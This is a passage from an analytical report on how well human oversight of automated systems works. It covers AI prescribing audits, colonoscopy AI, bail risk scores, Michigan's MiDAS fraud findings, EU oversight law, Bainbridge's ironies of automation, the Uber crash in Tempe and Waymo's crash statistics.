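The 3/k rule for audits that find no errors also applies to Utah's early stages, where a clean record would prove little. The table gives the rule's upper bound on the error rate and the chance (0.999^n) that an AI making one serious error in every 1,000 cases would have a clean record after n cases.

| Cases with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
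|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |

A test on 100 acne patients is enough to expose an AI that often gets things wrong, but even a perfect record would be compatible with a failure rate of one in 34. After 500 patients, a perfect record would be compatible with a rate of one in 168. Either rate may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin. For a drug that can cause serious bleeding, even the lower rate, about six failures in 1,000 patients, would be high.

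These are best cases, because they assume the doctors notice every error. If they notice only half, the upper bound after 500 apparently clean cases is about 1.2%. The reviewers in Utah judge a recommendation the AI has already made, and when the British mammogram readers could see their AI's marks, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed. Some of the high agreement could therefore come from doctors going along with the AI. Having some of the doctors choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice would test this.

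The pilots don't require perfect agreement with doctors. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 7% would have about a 29% chance of passing Nolla's test, which requires agreement in at least 95 of 100 cases. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla's system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of its internal test cases, which is close enough to the threshold that chance could affect whether it passes.

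Few patients will test the requirement to miss no hard stops, although it sounds stricter. Suppose 2% of applicants should be turned away. The first 100 would include about two of them, and catching both would still leave a 95% upper bound of 78% on the miss rate. Catching all ten among the first 500 would lower the bound to 26%. Because hard stops are fixed rules, Nolla can find faulty ones much more effectively by running thousands of invented patients through them beforehand. However, it can't use those tests to measure how many real patients fail to mention that they are pregnant.

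Sampling afterwards mainly helps reviewers spot changes that affect many patients, such as a bad software update. A random check of 10% has a 10% chance of including any particular error. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and one each month was seriously wrong, reviewers would take ten months on average to find one. The agreements partly compensate by requiring doctors to review every reported injury, but that catches only harm that somebody connects to the prescription.

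### Colonoscopy after AI

A severe injury or critical failure in one of the newer pilots is supposed to pause the AI and send every case back to doctors. That plan works only if enough doctors are available and still good at the job. The most discussed evidence that working with AI might make doctors worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. The AI highlights possible growths on the screen.

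The usual measure of a doctor's performance at colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at several centres, comparing the colonoscopies they did without AI before and after the centres began using it routinely. The detection rate in these unaided examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or about six fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 100. Doctors with higher detection rates tend to have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, so a real drop of this size would matter.

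Published objections, summarised by Margondai and colleagues, give good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the searching. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, though one would expect them to if the doctors had got worse at looking.

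None of this shows that the doctors kept their skill. The study included so few doctors that a real decline in the other measures could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. But the study was observational, so it can't distinguish a change in the doctors from a change in their patients, and the objections about patients and withdrawal times directly concern this limitation.

Later work has not confirmed the decline. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which doctors who used AI became neither better nor worse. The benefit of the AI is also less settled than early trials suggested. Some studies in ordinary practice found smaller gains in detection, although in a large randomised one the gain held up. The AI also leads doctors to remove 11 to 39% more growths that turn out to be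 harmless, and no randomised trial has yet shown that it prevents cancers or deaths.

Even before the dispute is settled, a hospital could have its doctors do some colonoscopies without AI every month, on patients chosen at random. This would let it track the doctors' unaided detection rate and keep them in practice.

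## Bail, benefits and hiring decisions that need a human signature

A doctor checks an AI mainly to catch its mistakes. When a court, public agency or employer uses a scoring system, many people also think that nobody should go to jail, lose a benefit or miss out on a job unless a person has decided it. On that view, a human decision might be worth having even if it made the results no more accurate, though it could also make them worse. Researchers and courts have looked closely at how American bail judges, a Michigan benefits agency, and European recruiters and bankers used such systems.

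### Judges who override a risk score

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 such cases, decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm there adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age and earlier arrests, and gives scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detaining the 16% of defendants with the highest score for new arrests and releasing everyone else. Judges see the recommendation and can override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

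The law requires these judges to release most defendants and lets them detain someone only for risk of misconduct, which means missing court or getting arrested again. Because their task is so narrow, their decisions are easier to score than most.

Comparing misconduct rates alone would still be unfair to lenient judges, who might release riskier people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, they ask what would have happened if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is

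Δ = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A positive Δ means the overrides made things worse. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm gets a Δ of zero.

The algorithm's misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who would miss court or be arrested again, is hard to estimate because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the court assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so they all see similar defendants, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. Angelova and colleagues plot the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extend the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that score were released. If the court had released all the defendants the algorithm recommended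 releasing, just over 80% of the total, the misconduct rate would have been about 13.8%. The judges released 83% of defendants, with a misconduct rate of 15.9%.

After allowing for chance, the study estimates that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have. Across all judges, discretion raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though that estimate is much less certain, with a plausible range from about 40% to nearly all of them.

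If these estimates are right, the jailed defendants were on average no riskier than those who were released. Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants to about 14.7%. But the number who missed court or were arrested again would have risen from about 13 to 15 in every 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only violent crimes, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The less accurate judges weren't giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since the more accurate ones tended to be fairer too. Judges may still have had goals the study didn't measure. For example, a judge might release a riskier defendant who has children to look after. The study can show that such a judge departs from the legal test, but not that the judge predicts badly.

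The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The data were too noisy to rate each judge reliably, so the study compares judges who very likely did worse than the algorithm with all the rest. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so other information must have helped them. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as if the extra facts had only distracted them.

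In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race. Court records also show that the weaker judges reacted to things that predict little. They were harsher on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address. After police arrested an unrelated released defendant for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next few shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Years of experience made no clear difference, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

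The better judges also ordered drug treatment and supervision more often, and set cash bail less often. If treatment prevents misconduct, some of their advantage came from helping defendants rather than predicting their behavior.

None of the judges had much chance to learn about the defendants. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video link and usually lasted less than five minutes. Most asked the defendant no questions, and the prosecutor was almost never there. The study is therefore strong evidence against quick overrides based on paperwork, but much weaker evidence about what a judge could add after a proper conversation.

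### Fraud findings in Michigan

The comparison between bail judges and the algorithm rests on estimates, because the judges kept making the decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, let a computer system called MiDAS make many of its benefit fraud findings alone between October 2013 and August 2015.

MiDAS ran on flowcharts that the agency called logic trees. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes them in detail. When an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 days, or 14 by post, the logic trees required a finding of fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant said any false information was unintentional. The agency then demanded the money back, usually with a penalty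 of several times the amount, and could take it from tax refunds and wages.

In 2017 Michigan finished reviewing the unemployment fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for cases with and without an investigator.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
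|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A higher figure, 93%, is better known, and University of Michigan (2024) repeats it. It comes from an earlier review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the cases.

Investigators probably prevented some false accusations, but the table can't show how many, because the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest. A reversal also doesn't always mean the claimant owed nothing. According to the agency, most reversals involved people who had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess.

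A 44% reversal rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives part of the explanation. By then, reviewers had checked 14,454 of the cases that had some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had spread a person's wages for a whole quarter evenly over the weeks. One claimant, Khadija Cole, supposedly earned exactly $733.45 every week for three months. With wages averaged this way, someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have done both at once.

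In the interim review, averaging wages accounts for reversals in about 34% of cases, and all other reasons combined account for about 13%. An investigator who applied the agency's rule perfectly would still have accused innocent people. The rule was a planning decision that managers had made long before any case reached an investigator.

The names of agency employees appear beside all but one of the relevant entries in Michelle Davison's file. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address where, she says, she no longer lived, and a later letter to the same address came back as undeliverable. She gave the agency a new address in December 2014, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. In January 2015 the agency issued another fraud finding against her. She won her appeal in 2017, after the state had taken her tax refund.

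Staff applied the same logic trees as the computer, so a case handled by a person did not necessarily involve any judgement. Consultants had earlier suggested that MiDAS should only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with a recommendation, but not to agree with it. The consultants also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

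People elsewhere in the agency could do little either. According to a 2021 opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the head of the unit collecting the debts had no power to stop a collection. When people called her unit to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service. A lawyer who ran the policy unit testified that he had advised against the logic trees and that nobody acted on his advice.

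Claimants could appeal to a judge within 30 days. An appeal is a form of escalation that the person affected has to start, so it works only if that person knows there is something to appeal. The agency resolved 4,955 cases through appeals, about 7% of the total. It later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Its *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says that trained staff now investigate and decide every case, and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. Contacting them is the step most likely to help, because the agency's wage records rarely show whether somebody meant to deceive it.

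### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

Michigan's investigators had to follow the system's rules, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people who knew a system was biased and were free to ignore it. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

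The applicants were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their choices had done. About a third worked without AI. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

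Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed their preference for women but not their nationality bias. With the generic AI, they favoured men, so the AI influenced their choices despite the warning.

But participants didn't follow the AI's advice closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This is very different from the automation bias of the mammogram readers, and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was aversion to the AI's advice. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

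The Commission's own summary of EU Policy Lab (2025) suggests that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The professionals followed so little of the generic AI's advice that they probably discriminated less against women than the AI would have done alone. But they discounted the fair AI's advice just as much, so they weren't singling out the biased recommendations for correction. Changing the AI had a clearer effect on gender bias than warning the person using it.

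Participants also had a reason not to correct the bias. The generic AI predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one, and most participants would have earned more by following either AI than by making their own choices. The stakes were only a few euros, but real recruiters face a similar conflict. The 13 participants who were interviewed said they represented their employer's perspective, and they showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

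### What European law asks of the overseer

Two EU laws rely on a person to prevent this sort of harm. Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. It requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Mitchell and colleagues observe that rules like these do little to address whether anyone can realistically do all this for each decision.

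Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows most high-risk systems to run without a human in the loop, as long as a person watches and can intervene. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

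As adopted in 2016, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

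A firm can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone sign whatever the computer produces. European data protection authorities say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

If Michigan's system had been subject to EU law, Article 22 would have applied to the findings that MiDAS made alone, although a government could have passed a law to authorise them, with safeguards. The agency could have argued that a person made the other findings, but the examiners had to follow logic trees and seem to have had no real authority to change anything. The AI Act might not have covered MiDAS, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people.

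Article 14 doesn't yet apply. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives a start date of 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, so it also postpones the duties in Article 26.

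The extra time would let regulators find out whether oversight works. Walter (2023) argues that organisations should use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that particular use. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the law should require such proof. It cites British child welfare experts who corrected bad advice from an algorithm, but also an experiment in which participants didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked.

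### Legitimacy and blame

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly can't do what oversight policies ask of them. He says the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and lets officials and vendors blame the human when something goes wrong. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. A democratic body would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

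The Michigan lawsuit contains a good example of what he fears. Two companies that had helped build and manage MiDAS asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that human examiners had decided at least four of the five plaintiffs' cases, so automated decisions could not have injured those plaintiffs. The companies could make this argument only because there were people in the process. The court rejected it because the examiners and the computer had applied the same logic trees.

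A rule requiring a human decision can also restrain an agency. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told Michigan that an automated system may not make fraud determinations. The state agency's director disputed this, but the department formally found that Michigan had broken federal regulations, and its review led the agency to reopen old cases. Without such a rule, the department would have had to argue about error rates that nobody had yet measured. Green's objection is stronger against a rule that only requires a person to be present than against one that requires a real investigation.

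The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned about the overseer, whose position she describes in a 2019 paper as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, she argues, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* applies this idea to companies that make experienced staff sign off on AI's work. If a company gives them more than they can check, blaming them for a mistake is unfair and doesn't fix the cause.

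Blame can also shift from the person to the algorithm. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation has less to fear if the defendant then commits a crime. A junior examiner with no say over the system is much closer to the person Elish describes, who takes the blame when the system fails.

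In Michigan, almost nobody was held responsible. The district court dismissed the claims against three managers. An appeals court then ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023) that the two remaining supervisors were entitled to judgment because the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law. A separate $20 million settlement came almost nine years after the harm.

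Holding decision-makers more visibly to account doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

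### When a human decision is worth having anyway

Defenders of human decisions can accept most of this evidence and still want a person to decide. Someone accused of fraud can reasonably expect a person to listen to their answer before acting on the accusation. They may also need to explain facts that don't fit on a form, and to deal with an official who has to give reasons. *Better Together*, an article on human oversight under the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness alongside freedom from discrimination.

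Appeals in Michigan give this argument some practical support. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions, and hearings with claimants often brought out facts the agency had never seen.

But respect for the person affected can't justify every human decision, because a mistaken decision may also harm that person. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the city could have released about 1,950 more people a year without raising the misconduct rate. A defendant jailed because a judge read a report and overrode the algorithm gains very little dignity from the judge's involvement.

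The argument holds only if the decision-maker has the time, information and authority to refuse. The bail judges had complete authority and used it often, but they had only a few minutes and no real conversation with the defendant. Michigan's examiners could have made phone calls, but the rules still treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. The professionals in the European experiment could refuse any recommendation and knew which AI was biased, but they got no feedback to help them learn when to refuse.

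To check whether human review is working, an organisation can record how long staff spend on each decision and whether they contacted the person affected. It can include test cases where the recommendation is known to be wrong and see who objects. It can also require as much explanation for agreeing with a recommendation as for disagreeing. Staff have little real authority to refuse a recommendation if doing so requires a manager's permission or makes them fall behind on their targets. They are also likely to develop approval fatigue if nearly every case is routine.

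Giving reviewers enough time is expensive, so it makes sense to concentrate that time on decisions that could seriously hurt someone. MiDAS could have cleared claims automatically and left every accusation to an investigator. A bail court could release defendants without a hearing when the algorithm recommends it, and have judges hear the 16% it would detain. Pretrial officers, who already recommend overriding the algorithm in about 8% of cases, could refer those cases to a judge too. Judges would then hear at most about a quarter of defendants, and could give each one 20 minutes instead of five.

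## Drivers and pilots who supervise automation

Someone supervising a self-driving car may have two or three seconds to step in after an hour with nothing to do, while even a bail judge with a full list has a few minutes for each defendant. Research on factories, aircraft and cars suggests that people are worse at supervising automation than at doing the task themselves, even though supervising sounds easier. Robotaxis now also provide a large test of what happens when a company removes the supervisor.

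### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about people who run industrial plants. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, these are watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

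Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Physical skills fade without use, so after a long spell of monitoring, an expert who could once bring a process to a new level in a few smooth steps can overshoot and have to correct, as a novice does. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people build it only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would never learn to do so.

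The operator also lacks information. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that, and has to handle an unusual problem knowing less about the process than a manual operator normally would.

People are bad at watching, even when a firm asks them only to watch and call for help. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers look at a pointer moving round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Citing his work, Bainbridge concludes that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for much more than half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm has to do the watching instead, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators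 write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Rare failures are hard to catch even for an operator who has just started a shift. If a machine has worked for months, the operator has good reason to expect it to work today, and so checks it less and is slower to take an odd reading seriously. People who supervise more reliable machines are therefore less attentive and get less practice. This is the irony in Bainbridge's title, and it led her to suggest that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

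Her other remedies depend on how quickly a failure unfolds. Where stopping is cheap and simple, the system should shut itself down. Where the operator has several minutes, practice on a simulator or a short period of manual control in each shift may be enough. Where the operator has only seconds, she thinks a reliable automatic response is necessary. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks the system should not be built. A car at 45 miles an hour seems to fall into this last group.

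### Drivers who watched themselves crash

Carmakers have mostly tried to solve the problem by keeping drivers' eyes on the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments for Volvo with 106 drivers, which found that eyes on the road are not enough. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the two most relevant experiments, which involved 76 of those drivers.

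Each driver sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car round a test track for half an hour, at up to 70 kilometres an hour. The Volvo seemed to drive itself, although someone in the back seat was controlling it. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a rubbish bag or a stationary dummy car about 60 metres ahead. The Volvo did not react or warn the driver, who had about three seconds to steer or brake.

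Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had told all 76 drivers that the system had limits and that they might have to intervene, for example if there was an object in the lane, and 60 had received classroom training. Making drivers keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes either.

Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and all reported high trust in the automation. They gave these answers after the crash, which may have influenced them, and some people may react less urgently to a bag on a test track than to a child on a street. Attention still played a part, since 70% of those who crashed had spent relatively little time looking at the road during the previous half hour. By the last three seconds, however, they could see the object but did not believe they had to respond to it.

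*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compares ordinary driving with supervising a Level 2 system, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to watch constantly. Drivers made their first move later, and with less time left before a collision, when they supervised the system than when they drove themselves. Most manual drivers began responding before the hazard became urgent.

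### Pilots who can fly but lose their place

Airline pilots have supervised automation far longer than drivers have, and they get much more training. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which skills pilots retain. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a NASA simulator with different amounts of automation.

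The pilots' manual flying skills held up well. Only two of the 16 practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells pilots how to steer, yet the group rarely strayed from course, height or speed on the approach to landing. They had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and moves to the next step of the route. Only one pilot finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning a landing by at least two nautical miles, and three went below the minimum height.

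Casner and colleagues also secretly turned off the system that warns of faulty instruments, then made some instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong. But when a heading indicator drifted, only nine of the 16 worked out the cause. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half of the 16 set it off at least four times.

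Part of the explanation may be that pilots' minds wander more when the autopilot is flying. The researchers asked pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 6.9% when they flew by hand without steering guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors.

The study covered 16 pilots and had no earlier test of them, so it can't prove that they had once been better. A researcher playing the copilot had also been told not to point out mistakes, which a real colleague would do. But Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment that did follow people over time. Pilots trained until they were proficient, then didn't fly for four months. They kept their hand skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures and keep track of the flight.

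The skills that faded, such as working out where the aircraft is and what should happen next, are the ones a supervisor needs most. They are much closer to planning than holding a heading, which is an execution decision. The Straits Times mentions that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then, but this mainly exercises the skills that last anyway. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice in navigating and diagnosing faults. That practice may need careful design, because pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better in the test.

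Margondai and colleagues call aviation the best-established case of machines eroding human skill and find mixed evidence elsewhere, including the disputed colonoscopy study. People who habitually used satellite navigation showed a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years, but pooled classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a language model can take over that decision too. Margondai and colleagues treat this difference as a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the evidence on pilots, who lost the most skill in the mental tasks that the computer had been doing for them.

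### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

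| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back its brakes for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
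| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The software could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path.

Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, and otherwise it would slow gently. Uber relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car alerted her only a fifth of a second before impact.

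The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and stop in time, so an attentive operator could have done what Uber expected. But this operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB, reviewing decades of research, says that people are very poor at monitoring automation and detect failures less often when failures are rare.

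Uber had removed other protections. Five months earlier, it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Its system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos.

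When testing resumed that December, Uber put two people in each car again, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and added cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. The human-factors site Visual Expert finds that ranking hard to reconcile with the agency's own view of how badly people monitor machines.

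### Taking the supervisor away

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs about 4,000 robotaxis. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. Compared with that estimate, it reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 357 fewer in which an airbag went off, counting its own crashes whoever was at fault. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 841 fewer crashes with any injuries. The approximate totals in the table are calculated from these differences and the percentages.

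| Crashes over 271 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag went off | 435 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,030 | 185 | 82% |

The crash rates for human drivers come from police reports and estimates of how far people drive. Waymo raises the human count of injury crashes with a 32% correction because drivers don't report every minor crash, while the company has to report all of its own. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters.

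The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion after studying about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. To make the comparison fair, its researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that people would normally have reported only 22% of them to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

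Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers. A new car with good automatic emergency braking would beat it too, so part of Waymo's advantage may have little to do with its driving software. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University adds that overall totals can hide strange failures and traffic jams. Quartz (2026) points out that the cars also keep to roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to compare deaths alone.

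These are good reasons to doubt that Waymo is 82% safer than a sober driver in a modern car, but much weaker reasons to put a supervisor back. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's cars had one injury crash for about every 73,000 hours of driving. A full-time supervisor would see one roughly every 37 years, and could not have prevented them all, because other drivers caused some. Smaller problems would come up more often, but Mackworth's evidence suggests that the supervisor's attention would start to slip within the first half hour.

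Waymo keeps people available for situations the car has trouble handling. If traffic cones block a lane, for example, the car can send its camera views and a question to a remote worker, who might say which lane is open or suggest a path. The car still does the driving and can reject the suggestion. This kind of escalation avoids most of the problems Bainbridge described. The worker doesn't have to watch for a rare event, because the car's request alerts them to it, and the car can usually wait while they look at the scene.

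Remote help works only if the system can detect when it needs help. Uber's car changed its classification of the woman several times in three seconds, and a better-designed system could have slowed down in response. The car kept its speed instead. When it predicted a collision, only 1.2 seconds remained, which was too little time for a remote worker to read a question and answer it.

Tesla has used both approaches. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which it sells to car owners, can handle most of a trip but leaves the driver responsible for watching and taking over, much like the volunteers on Volvo's test track. Its robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car, and in January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides without one. Outsiders can't easily compare the crash rates of these robotaxis with those of Waymo's. According to ConsumerAffairs,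 the IIHS could calculate a driverless crash rate for Waymo because the company voluntarily reports its mileage, which operators don't have to disclose.

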